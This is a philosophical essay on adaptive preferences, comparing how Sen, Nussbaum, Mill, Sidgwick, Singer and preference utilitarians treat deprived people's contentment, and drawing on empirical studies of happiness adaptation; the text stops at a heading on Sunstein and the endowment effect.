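The fox in the fable once wanted the grapes, but Sen is more concerned with people who have never wanted some basic good, because they have always lived without it or have been told that it is not for them. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987) describes deprived people who limit their desires to what seems feasible and take pleasure in small mercies. This is sensible because it protects them from disappointment, but neither their happiness nor the satisfaction of their desires then shows how badly off they are. Sen adds that great inequalities often last "by making allies out of the deprived".

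Sen's best-known illustration is a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, a year after famine struck Bengal. The respondents included many widows and widowers. By Nussbaum's figures, 45.6 per cent of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did so, and none chose "indifferent", which Sen regarded as the more subjective answer. Yet widows in India tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, and that utilitarians then treat this distorted result as authoritative.

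The contrast does not by itself show that the widows had adapted. It compares what these widows said with what was generally true of widows, so medical examinations of the same people would make it stronger evidence. The widows may have been younger than the widowers, or less willing to complain to an official. The survey also asked people to judge their health, and a woman who wrongly thinks she is well may still strongly want to be healthy. The figures are therefore a better reason to doubt surveys of satisfaction than to doubt preferences themselves.

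Mortality figures do not depend on how women describe their own condition. Sen reports that in the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 97 in the less developed countries as a whole and 93 in India. If India had matched the African average of 102, it would have had about 30 million more women. Women seem to live longer than men when they get similar food and medical attention, so Sen takes the shortage as a sign of neglect. The figures are much better evidence of deprivation than the 1944 survey, though they cannot show what the women who died wanted.

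### Why giving up on opera is harmless

As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Other children want to be basketball stars or to fly like birds. Most of them drop these ambitions when they discover what they can do, and nobody thinks that they have suffered an injustice. But much like the fox, they stopped wanting what they could not get, without any deliberate plan to do so.

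Elster's account of how adaptive preferences form covers harmless cases as well as harmful ones. Nussbaum distinguishes them by the object of the desire. Unlike a short man who gives up on professional basketball, feudal peasants who did not aspire to political equality had given up something that human beings have a right to. To make this distinction, she argues, we need a theory of justice and of central goods, which Elster does not supply.

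Nussbaum is a little unfair to Elster when she reads him as measuring a person's autonomy by how many unattainable things that person wants. Elster calls it absurd to say that people become freer by having more such wants, and treats the wants only as evidence that someone's desires have not all shrunk to fit his circumstances. He also says that freedom depends on both the number and the importance of the things a person is free to do. But Nussbaum thinks he needs a theory of importance.

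A defender of Elster might try to do without such a theory by saying that adaptation is troubling only when other people could remove the obstacle. No reform could make most people into great singers, but the owner of the kiln could pay women equally tomorrow. This explains Nussbaum's own examples, but a government could also buy a yacht for a man who has given up wanting one because he can't afford it, and he has no complaint if it doesn't. To explain why Jayamma's pay matters more than his yacht, we have to appeal to the importance of the goods themselves.

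A utilitarian can also reply that equal pay might bring Jayamma far more satisfaction over her life than the yacht would bring the man, even though she does not ask for it now. If so, the utilitarian can explain the difference between the two cases by their effects on welfare, without a list of entitlements. Nussbaum's argument against utilitarianism is strongest when a deprived person would be no more satisfied after the reform.

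### Deprivation that nobody minds

Nussbaum says that even if a government could reliably make people content with a very low standard of living, this would not settle whether their lives were good or their treatment right. She quotes Sen's remark that when someone cannot get the nourishment she needs, the failure is "itself important", and not only because she is dissatisfied. On her view, being undernourished, illiterate or unable to leave the house is bad even if the person does not mind.

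Nussbaum would think undernourishment mattered even if every undernourished person had freely chosen to be content with it. This gives a reason to care about certain goods directly, in addition to the argument from adaptation, which shows why we should distrust desire.

A preference utilitarian may not share the intuition. Heathwood's doubt about giving people things that will never interest them applies equally to giving the vote to someone who will never care about politics. Food is a more convincing example for Nussbaum, but nearly everyone wants food, and it affects how people feel whether they think about it or not.

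The claim that deprivation matters in itself can also mean two things. It may mean that the deprived woman's life goes worse for her, which contradicts the preference theory of welfare. Or it may mean that she has suffered an injustice, even if her life goes no worse. Someone who identifies welfare with satisfied preferences can accept the second claim if he gives up welfarism, the view that only welfare counts. A utilitarian cannot accept it, because utilitarianism includes welfarism. The second claim is enough for Nussbaum, since she is choosing principles for a constitution.

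### Central capabilities

Nussbaum's alternative begins with capabilities, a term Sen also uses. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame. The introduction to her book, *Feminism and International Development*, describes how unequal law and custom leave women with fewer of these opportunities. Many women, for instance, lack the property rights that men have, or do all the housework after a full day of paid work.

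Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes health, bodily integrity, political liberty and the opportunity to seek employment and hold property on equal terms with men. She presents it as a basis for politics that people with very different religions and ways of life could accept, not as a full account of what makes a life good. Sen has declined to endorse a list, although Nussbaum thinks he relies on one in practice. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he says that capabilities have to depend on public reasoning.

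Nussbaum thinks the state should secure opportunities and let citizens choose whether to use them. A woman must be able to take a job outside the home, but she may stay at home if she prefers. Nussbaum accepts that people will sometimes use their opportunities badly because ignorance or fear has shaped their desires, and she would protect their freedom to do so as long as they do not harm others. But she does not think those desires should determine which opportunities the constitution protects, just as a state can let its citizens choose a religion without letting them vote on whether others have that freedom.

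When society chooses these basic principles, Nussbaum counts a habitual preference for having one of the central capabilities, but not an equally habitual preference for going without it. She would therefore count the preference of a woman who favours votes for women because she grew up with that view, but not that of a woman who opposes them for the same reason. Nussbaum distrusts preferences in general because of their origins, but she uses her list of capabilities to decide which ones count.

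People's desires still help to make and justify the list. Nussbaum at first gave property rights little attention because she associated them with American opposition to redistributing wealth. Women in India persuaded her that owning land in their own names mattered a great deal to them, so she gave property a more prominent place. She regards such desires as good evidence when people express them as equals, without intimidation and with some knowledge of the alternatives.

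Nussbaum disagrees with the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who thinks that a desire matters only because satisfying it brings pleasure or because it draws attention to something valuable for other reasons. She replies that we respect people partly by giving weight to what they want. If the great majority of people had not wanted the central capabilities for a long period, there might still be arguments that these capabilities were good for people, but one important political reason for securing them would be missing.

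### Whether any regime could cite the desires it has formed

Nussbaum sees a problem with giving desire even this limited role. If desires are so easily shaped, a regime could teach its subjects to want what it provides and then cite their contentment as a reason to keep it.

She replies first that culture does not shape people completely. The ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus remarked that no argument can convince a hungry person that he is not hungry. Nussbaum thinks that desires for food, security, health, movement and the use of reason are fairly permanent in people, and that culture can weaken but not remove them. This is convincing for hunger but much less so for voting or equal pay, which many people have lived without demanding. Even in the case of food, the women of Andhra Pradesh did not consider themselves malnourished. Nussbaum also admits that aggression is a robust human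 desire, so a desire is not worth satisfying just because it is robust.

Her second reply uses Elster's contrast between adaptation and learning. Women who learn to read are glad of it and do not want to become illiterate again. Women who have learned to stand up to domestic violence, or have gained better sanitation or political rights, do not want to go back either. Nussbaum says none of the stories she tells could plausibly run in reverse. If the women had merely adapted to new surroundings, their old preferences should return if the old conditions did. She infers that they have learned something, and that a constitution that secures these goods is likely to keep people's support.

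Some women return to the veil or to life at home after trying the alternative. Nussbaum answers that they have changed how they live without giving up the right to choose. Her example is Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed a campaign to make it compulsory. A counterexample to Nussbaum would require women who had experienced all the central capabilities and who, with full information and without intimidation, wanted to deny them to all women. This is a high standard, because a woman can decide that an opportunity is of no use to her without wanting to take it from others.

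But the test can also weaken the case for an item Nussbaum favors. She had added the ability to live in a fruitful relationship with animals and nature to her list because Scandinavian colleagues urged her to, but some South Asian participants thought it unimportant. She found that people who are used to nature can get used to living without it, and vice versa. She says this should lower our confidence in the item, though she still believes it belongs on the list.

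Elster himself did not think one-way change proves learning. He notes that addiction can also be irreversible, and that people can lose a preference they learned. Privilege is a more serious problem for Nussbaum. She observes that people used to being pampered become unusually discontented when the pampering stops. A husband who has always had a wife to do the housework may be just as unwilling to give that up as his wife is to give up reading. Nussbaum has to rely on her list to explain why the wife's unwillingness supports literacy but the husband's does not support servitude.

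A utilitarian may also want more evidence, as the invented figures for the Industrial Revolution illustrate. People with industrial desires refuse to return to a life they now rate at 4, even though they used to be more satisfied with it than they are with industrial life. Their refusal shows what they prefer after the change, but not whether the change increased their total satisfaction.

Nussbaum's reply is also in some tension with her second premise. She says that regimes which deny people the central capabilities tend to be unstable. But if people adapt to injustice, unjust arrangements should often last a long time, as feudalism and the subordination of women did. She can reconcile the two by saying that such arrangements become unstable once people have experienced something better. This is plausible, but it gives an unjust regime a reason to prevent people from experiencing anything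 better.

Nussbaum is less hopeful about the people who benefit from injustice. She retells "Haimanti", a 1913 story by Rabindranath Tagore, whose narrator loves and respects his educated young wife. When his family mistreats her and her health fails, he knows he could save her by taking her away. He obeys his father instead, and she dies. He understands his own cowardice, but custom has become part of who he is. Nussbaum concludes that men may take several generations to accept women as equals, and points to the Nordic countries as evidence that they can. In the meantime she would rely on the list of capabilities rather than wait for everyone's informed desires to support it.

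The evidence of one-way change is most useful where people know both conditions and are free to return to the old one, and there it supports the case for clean water and literacy quite well. But a preference utilitarian can use it too, since it shows what people prefer once they know the alternatives. Where informed desires conflict with Nussbaum's list of capabilities, she follows the list, which she justifies mainly by an intuitive idea of a life worthy of human dignity. Harsanyi, who distrusted moral intuitions as products of upbringing, could ask why upbringing should distort desires more than intuitions about dignity.

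## The case for happiness, and whether happiness adapts as well

When people have learned to want little, hedonists ask how their lives feel to them, whereas Nussbaum judges their desires against a list of capabilities and Harsanyi corrects those desires for ignorance and poor reasoning. If someone gets what she wants and feels no better, a hedonist can say that it did her no good. He can also recommend something she has never wanted if it would make her happier. This is an advantage only if circumstances shape people's feelings less than they shape their desires, and Sen thinks that deprived people learn to be happy with little as well as to want little.

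### What pleasure is

Bentham held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. He treated pleasure as a single kind of feeling that varies in amount, so that a children's game is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Nussbaum (2004), in *Mill between Aristotle & Bentham*, admires his abhorrence of suffering, including that of animals, but thinks he made life simpler than it is. The pleasure of eating a steak is very different from the pleasure of hearing Mahler's Tenth Symphony, and Bentham never discusses what such pleasures have in common. Nussbaum suggests that he was thinking mainly about pain, which is more plausibly a single sensation.

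Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge philosopher who wrote *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), defined pleasure as a feeling that intelligent beings at least implicitly apprehend as desirable when they have it, not as a sensation common to all pleasures. A steak and a symphony both give pleasure because each feels worth having at the time. One pleasure is greater than another if it is preferable simply as a feeling, leaving aside its causes and effects. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, point out that the definition does not limit pleasure to intelligent beings. A feeling can fit it even if no intelligent being ever has that feeling, just as a mushroom can be poisonous even if nobody ever eats it.

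If "desirable" in Sidgwick's definition of pleasure means "what a person would want if her desires were in harmony with reason", we can't know what pleasure is until we know what is good, but a hedonist wants to explain what is good by means of pleasure. Singer and de Lazari-Radek therefore think Sidgwick more probably meant a feeling that people want for its own sake while they have it. Their alternative comes from the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, who describe pleasure as a "hedonic gloss" that the brain adds to other sensations. But if the gloss is just another feeling, as sweetness is just another taste, a hedonist has to explain why that feeling is the good one. Some people might not want it, and then hedonism would fail Railton's test that what is good for someone must have some attraction for her. Singer and de Lazari-Radek admit that the problem needs more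 work. They are also unsure how to answer the philosopher Adam Shriver, who argues from brain research that pleasure and pain are not opposite ends of one scale. Sidgwick supposed that they were, and anyone who subtracts one from the other must assume the same.

If Sidgwick's definition is right, hedonism depends partly on desire. It ignores what a woman wants her life to contain, but not whether she wants the feelings she is having. Desire has a much smaller role here, and upbringing has a harder time distorting it, because her family can more easily teach her that schooling is not for her than teach her to like having a toothache.

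### Why Singer gave up the preference view

Singer defended the preference view for decades before he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued for Sidgwick's hedonism in their 2014 book *The Point of View of the Universe*. Schultz writes in a review of the book that Singer now accepts that neither Hare's theory of moral language nor the preference view improved on Sidgwick.

These two changes of mind are connected. Hare's argument required an impartial judge to weigh everyone's desires. Singer and de Lazari-Radek, drawing on Parfit, now hold that reason can discover truths about what we ought to do, whatever we want. Someone who believes this can ask directly what is good instead of having to construct morality out of desires.

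Singer and de Lazari-Radek take one of their main examples from Parfit. A man cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any agony he will suffer on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. If only his present desires give him reasons, he has no reason to accept even a pinprick on Monday to avoid it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek conclude that he does have a reason to avoid the agony, and that this reason does not depend on what he now wants.

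This objection is strong against the view that all reasons come from present desires, but weaker against preference utilitarianism, which can count the man's desires on Tuesday, when he will very much want the pain to stop. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) answers the objection from irrational choices similarly, by weighing a person's present wish against the wishes of his future selves.

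Another of Parfit's cases is more damaging to preference utilitarianism. Someone offers to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure. Each morning you will wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have one at hand. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful as long as you satisfy it promptly. If every satisfied desire made your life better in proportion to its strength, you should accept the addiction, because you would satisfy a strong desire every day for the rest of your life. A hedonist can explain why you shouldn't accept, since satisfying the desire would give you no pleasure.

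Preference utilitarians usually reply that you would prefer not to become an addict, and that this preference about your life as a whole outweighs the daily ones. Tomasik makes a similar point about people who want things they do not like, since most of them wish they didn't have the craving. He admits that this doesn't cover every possible case, such as a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured, and who still wants it while in agony. The pig has no higher-order wish for the preference theorist to appeal to. Tomasik suggests giving most weight to the parts of the brain that register the agony, which brings the preference view close to hedonism.

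Sidgwick's positive argument is that if we reflect on what we value and set aside whatever is valuable only for its effects, we will be left with conscious states that are desirable in themselves. Singer and de Lazari-Radek also reach this conclusion by elimination. They examine several versions of the desire theory, find none satisfactory, and judge hedonism the most plausible alternative. They reject longer lists of goods partly because hedonism is itself a list with pleasure as its only item. But an argument against desire theories does not rule out adding knowledge or friendship to that list.

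An example shows why hedonism is an attractive response to the problem of adapted desires. Suppose a girl wants to leave school at twelve, as her mother did. Her happiness over her life will average 5 if she leaves and 7 if she stays. A theorist of actual preferences says that leaving is better for her, but a hedonist says it is worse because it would lower her average happiness by 2 points, and he needs no theory of justice to reach that conclusion.

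The same reasoning commits him to deceiving the wife whose husband once had an affair, since she also prefers the less happy life. He cannot call the schoolgirl's wish a mistake because it makes her less happy and still defer to the wife's because she has thought it through. A preference utilitarian can distinguish the two cases if he can show that the girl would change her mind if she knew more.

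### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill agreed with Bentham that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, but he held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he would ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to prefer it, he considered that one more valuable.

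Mill thinks some pleasures are so much better than others that no amount of the lesser ones would make up for losing them. In *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, Millgram compares this ranking with alphabetical order. Any word beginning with "j" comes before any word beginning with "k", and the second letter matters only when the first is the same. Likewise, if poetry is a higher pleasure than cards, a judge compares two lives by the poetry in them and considers the cards only to break a tie.

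Millgram thinks Mill needed such a ranking to defend liberty. Critics of utilitarianism have often supposed that a dictator could produce the most pleasure by handing out drugs and shallow amusements, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Mill thought liberty was worth more than anything people might gain by giving it up, and the idea of higher pleasures let him defend that view as a utilitarian. It also let him criticise contentment. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". Varouxakis and Philp (2019), in *Happiness and Utility*, print the line below Bentham's question of whether anyone else can know what pleases you better than you do. Mill thought someone could, if they knew both pleasures and you knew only one.

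Mill's judges are much better placed than most people to correct an adapted desire. A woman who learned to read as an adult can compare life with and without books, which a woman who never learned can't do. Mill thought some people who have known higher pleasures give them up because the capacity to enjoy them is like a tender plant, and dies if their work and company give them no chance to use it. So deprivation can take away the ability to enjoy a good as well as the desire for it.

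This explanation lets Mill dismiss people whose preferences contradict his view. If someone has tried poetry and prefers cards, Mill can say that she has lost the capacity for poetry and is no longer a competent judge. The test would then always confirm what educated Victorians already believed, unless he had independent evidence that a capacity had been lost. Judges also come from particular societies, and a husband who has known both equality and deference may prefer deference. Mill recognized a version of this problem. As Millgram explains, he held that an observed regularity is reliable only in circumstances like those in which people have observed it. So to show that people in a reformed society would still rank liberty so highly, he needed a psychological theory of how such preferences arise. Millgram finds the materials for one in the work of Mill's father, who explained desires by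 the pleasant and painful ideas that people associate with things.

Mill's interest in character had a personal source, a long depression he suffered as a young man. He recalled in his *Autobiography* asking himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realising that he would not. He credited Wordsworth's poetry with helping him recover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he then paid more attention to well-rounded development and to the place of feeling and culture in happiness. He still appealed to utility in *On Liberty* (1859), but to utility based on the permanent interests of human beings who can improve.

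Nussbaum traces this side of Mill to Aristotle, who thought happiness was a complete and active human life rather than a feeling. Aristotle thought that a person who slept through life would not be happy, even if he felt no pain. In his view, pleasure normally accompanies good activity, but not always. A brave soldier facing death feels pain, and the better his life has been, the more he has to lose. Aristotle still counts him as happy because he is acting well in a life he has chosen.

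Mill never explained how this idea fits with Bentham's, and Nussbaum says an uncharitable reader would call him confused. She prefers to think that he combined them in a roughly coherent way, giving activity and richness of life more importance than Bentham did, and pleasure and freedom from depression more than Aristotle did.

### What a theory of actual preferences leaves out

Nussbaum's reading of Mill suggests a criticism of economists' utilitarianism as well as of Bentham's. The criticism is that a theory of actual preferences starts, like Mill's, from what people prefer, but is unreliable because it drops his requirement that they know what they are comparing. Mill would not have consulted Jayamma about the value of equal pay until she had received it, but a theorist of actual preferences has to accept her ranking as it stands.

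Preference utilitarianism also drops Mill's distinction between kinds of pleasure. A preference for cards and a preference for poetry differ only in strength, so enough people who prefer cards can always outweigh those who prefer poetry. Developing a person's abilities adds no value to her life unless she wants it, although people who have never developed an ability seldom know what they are missing. The theory also gives no weight to feeling as such. If the young Mill had got every reform he wanted, his life would have been a great success by this standard, even though he would still have been miserable.

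In another respect the preference theory is broader than any form of hedonism, because it counts things that make no difference to anyone's experience. A scientist may care more about being right than about feeling sure that she is. The activity of her mind can have value under Mill's utilitarianism, but if only pleasures are good, the truth of her theory is no further benefit to her.

Informed-preference theorists can recover part of what the actual-preference theory leaves out. Harsanyi would also ask what someone would want if they knew more, and experience of both options is one kind of knowledge. But on Harsanyi's view, an informed preference makes something good for a person. On the most natural reading of Mill, the judges' preference is evidence that one pleasure is better, and that pleasure would be better even if nobody had ever compared the two.

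### Whether Mill was still a hedonist

If Mill's judges tell us only which of two pleasures is greater, then Mill is a hedonist of Bentham's kind with a different method of measurement. But quantities of pleasure can be added together, so if an hour of poetry gives 1,000 units of pleasure and an hour of cards gives 1, then 1,001 hours of cards are better than an hour of poetry. Mill seems to need something other than quantity to hold that no amount of cards could be better than an hour of poetry.

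Mill could say that some pleasures are better because of their quality. He would still be a hedonist in one sense, since only pleasures would be good in themselves, but a life with less pleasure could now be better than a life with more. If poetry is better because it uses the intellect and imagination, however, then using them seems to be what is good, and Mill has a substantive account of the good in which pleasure is one part. Sidgwick avoided this by treating differences in quality as differences in quantity. On his definition, if an experienced judge prefers the feeling that poetry gives her simply as a feeling, it is the greater pleasure, and if she prefers it for some other reason, her preference does not bear on how much pleasure there is.

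Millgram thinks that philosophers have spent too much effort looking for the right mathematical model of higher pleasures, such as one that makes them infinitely valuable. Mill was interested in why people come to prefer these pleasures, and any model that gives the same ranking would have suited him equally well. That is a fair point about Mill, but his successors still have to choose. If they value only the quantity of pleasure, they may have to approve of a contented society like Huxley's. They can object to such a society if they also value activity and development for their own sake, but that objection is no longer hedonistic. Nussbaum's view is close to this second option, and her capabilities include several of the things that Mill thought made pleasures higher.

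### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose years of experiences in advance, and once inside you would not know they were unreal. Nozick thought most of us would refuse because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a world people have made.

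People's refusal to enter the experience machine counts against hedonism only if they refuse because they think life in the machine would be worse for them, even though it would be more pleasant, and only if they are right. Hedonists can question both claims. Someone might refuse because she has children to look after, or because she doesn't trust the machine to keep working. Even if she refuses for her own sake, a hedonist can reply that she wants something that isn't good for her. Hedonists already believe that people do this, so the refusal troubles them less than it would trouble a preference theorist.

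A further reply is that people are attached to the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the scenario. He asked students to imagine that an official tells them they have been living in an experience machine by mistake, and offers to disconnect them. Of those told that their life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 46 per cent of those told nothing about it and half of those told that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

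Half of those with a life of luxury waiting outside the machine chose to stay in it. Most should have left if people cared about contact with reality above all, so this suggests that familiarity explains much of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine. It does not suggest that people care only about pleasure, because in the version that said nothing about life outside, about half gave up a familiar life for an unknown but real one. The prison version is weak evidence for either side, because a prisoner lacks freedom and company as well as pleasure.

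Other researchers changed different features of the case. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers asked students to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent time both in a machine and outside it. Most students rejected Nozick's original offer, but a small majority chose the machine for the stranger. In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent would enter the machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that gave the same experiences, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved how well they functioned in the real world. Dislike of tanks and electrodes therefore accounts for some of the refusals, but people still greatly prefer an improvement that leaves them in touch with the world.

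According to Schultz, Singer and de Lazari-Radek trust an intuition less if it can be explained by a psychological process that has no tendency to lead people to the truth. Attachment to the status quo is such a process, so these experiments give them a principled reason to discount part of the reaction to Nozick's machine, but not the preference for the second pill. Nussbaum would not expect the experiments to give a reason to discount that preference. She objects that Bentham treats people and animals as containers for pleasant sensations and cares what they do only because it may produce more of those sensations.

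The machine is also uncomfortably similar to an unjust society that has made its victims content. In both cases, someone else has arranged for a person to feel satisfied with a life she might reject if she knew more. A hedonist who sees nothing wrong with the machine in itself will struggle to find fault with the victims' contentment.

### Sen's charge against happiness

Sen's complaint about people who take pleasure in small mercies applies to happiness as well as to desire. If he is right about the facts, the schoolgirl in the earlier example will get used to her life after leaving school. Her happiness will then average 7 rather than 5, and a hedonist will have no grounds to object.

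The charge that happiness also adapts can mean two things. A deprived woman may really feel as good as a better-off woman, which is a problem for hedonism itself. Or she may feel worse but give the same answer to a survey because she uses the scale differently. In that case her happiness has not adapted, and a hedonist needs only a better way to measure it. Most of the evidence about adaptation comes from surveys, so it seldom distinguishes between these possibilities.

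### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known study is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman (1978). They interviewed 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois state lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people recently paralysed in accidents. Each person rated their general happiness from 0 to 5 and rated the pleasure of seven everyday activities, such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast.

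| Group | Present happiness | Everyday pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The study found no clear difference in general happiness between the winners and the comparison group, and the winners took less pleasure in ordinary things. But the accident victims were 0.86 points less happy than the comparison group, a large gap on a scale of 0 to 5, even though people often cite the study as proof that nothing makes a lasting difference to happiness. Readers were surprised that the victims' average was above the middle of the scale.

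The samples were small, and the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they had to rely on people's memories of how happy they had been before the win or the accident. The accident victims rated their past happiness at 4.41, far above the 3.32 that the comparison group gave for theirs. The victims may have been unusually happy people, but more likely their past looked better to them after the accident. To find out whether people adapt, researchers need to question the same people before and after.

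A much larger lottery study found less adaptation. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players who had won less, and the difference did not shrink over time. The effects on happiness and mental health were considerably smaller. Money seems to have changed how the winners judged their lives more than how they felt from day to day.

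### Disability, unemployment and poverty

Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used two panel surveys, which put the same questions to the same people year after year. He followed 679 people in Germany for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in Britain for shorter periods. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, with larger falls among people with more severe disabilities. If the standard deviation is 1.8 points on a scale of 0 to 10, that is a loss of between 0.7 and 2.3 points. Lucas found little recovery afterwards.

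Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same British survey, estimating that people recover 30 to 50 per cent of the loss, depending on the severity of the disability. The two studies differ in whom they count as disabled and in how they model the years that follow, so the amount of adaptation is uncertain, but neither found a full recovery.

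Unemployment also has a lasting effect on life satisfaction. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas et al., 2004) analysed 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany. Those who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and then recovered somewhat, but on average they did not return to their earlier level even after finding work again. People who had been unemployed before suffered just as much the next time. If unemployment simply taught people to expect less, a second spell should have hurt less than the first.

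Poverty is the case closest to Sen's concern. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, studied almost 54,000 people who lived in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell further the poorer they were. It showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor.

These findings count against the claim that people get used to anything, but they are weaker evidence against Sen. The Germans who became poor remembered being better off and had neighbours who still were. Sen was thinking of people who have lived with deprivation since birth, among others in the same position. A survey that records what happens when someone falls into poverty can't show how people who have always been poor feel.

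An experiment in Latin America studied people closer to the ones he had in mind. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2018) followed very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, some of whom a charity had chosen at random to receive a simple new house. The families with new houses became much more satisfied with their lives, but after about eight more months, 60 per cent of the gain had disappeared. The houses still kept out the rain, yet a government that went by satisfaction alone might conclude that most of the benefit of housing the poor is temporary.

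### Changes in feeling and changes in the scale

All these studies rely on survey answers, which depend on what people take the numbers to mean. Suppose a man rates his life at 8, loses the use of his legs in an accident, and rates his life at 7 a year later. He may feel almost as good as he used to. Or he may still feel as bad as he did just after the accident, but give a higher number because he now takes 10 to mean "as good as life can be for someone in a wheelchair".

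Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik, in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to correct for changes of this kind by comparing people's current ratings with their ratings of earlier periods in their lives. Americans' average reported happiness hardly changed between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although they became much richer. After the correction, Prati and Senik estimate that happiness rose substantially. The method assumes that people remember their past feelings reasonably well, and the results for accident victims in Brickman's study suggest they may not. But if the method is roughly right, some of what looks like adaptation is a change in how people use the scale.

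Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people how they feel at the moment. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age and background handheld computers that prompted them at random times for a week to record their mood. The patients' moods were not detectably worse, though healthy people expected them to be. Reporting a current mood requires less judgment about what a good life would be, so this looks more like real adaptation than a change in how people use the scale. With so few patients, the study could have missed a modest difference.

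Andreas Knabe and colleagues (2010), in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, asked employed and unemployed Germans to reconstruct the previous day and say how they had felt during each part of it. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives than the employed and felt worse when doing the same things. But they spent more of the day on activities they enjoyed, while the employed were at work. Over the whole day, the two groups felt about equally good on average.

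This result is awkward for a hedonist who wants to cite the panel studies, because they mostly measured life satisfaction, which is a judgement about one's life, not a feeling. Schultz notes that Singer and de Lazari-Radek reject life satisfaction as a measure of what is good because it is too changeable and can be high in people with surprisingly negative emotions. If they are right, the evidence that unemployment does lasting harm comes mainly from studies using the wrong measure, and the day-by-day evidence suggests that the harm to experience is small. A preference utilitarian has less difficulty, since unemployed people clearly prefer to have a job.

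Even if feelings adapt completely, a hedonist can still criticize deprivation that shortens people's lives, because it reduces their total happiness. If a woman's happiness stays at 7 for 45 years, her total is 315. If better food and medicine would have given her another 20 years at the same level, she has lost 140 to deprivation. Sen's figures on the women missing from India's population reflect losses of this kind, and the survivors' cheerfulness does not make up for them. But the argument doesn't extend to deprivations that do not harm people's health. If a woman without a vote or an education lives as long and as pleasantly as her brother, a hedonist cannot say that she is worse off than he is.

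## How counting present preferences can preserve the arrangements that formed them

A preference utilitarian can say that a woman who wants to vote but cannot is worse off than her brother, even if she lives as long and as pleasantly as he does. But whether she wants to vote may depend on whether the women around her have ever voted. Nussbaum begins her chapter on adaptive preferences with a passage from Tagore's "Letter from a Wife", in which a doctor sees how dirty the women's quarters of a house are and supposes that living there causes the women constant pain. The wife writes that he was wrong, because people with little regard for themselves do not think neglect unjust and so do not suffer from it. If asked what they wanted changed, these women would probably have named very little.

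Critics of preference utilitarianism think that a whole society can get stuck in this way:

1. Laws and customs give some people more schooling, property and authority than others.
2. People grow up under these laws and customs, and come to favour them more than they otherwise would.
3. Lawmakers ask which laws would best satisfy people's preferences, and they count the preferences people have now.
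4. The total favours the existing laws, so lawmakers keep them, and the next generation grows up under them too.

The result is status quo entrenchment, in which an arrangement continues because people judge it by preferences that it produced. This can be harmless, as in Britain, where most people would rather drive on the left because the law has always made them do it. The process can also fail at the second step. Some laws annoy people more the longer they live under them, and even where people grow attached to a law, the attachment may be too weak to affect the total.

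The economist von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares judging an economy by preferences it helped form to measuring tables with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks economists have kept assuming that preferences are fixed because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what individuals want. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the same problem for happiness surveys.

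### Sunstein and the endowment effect

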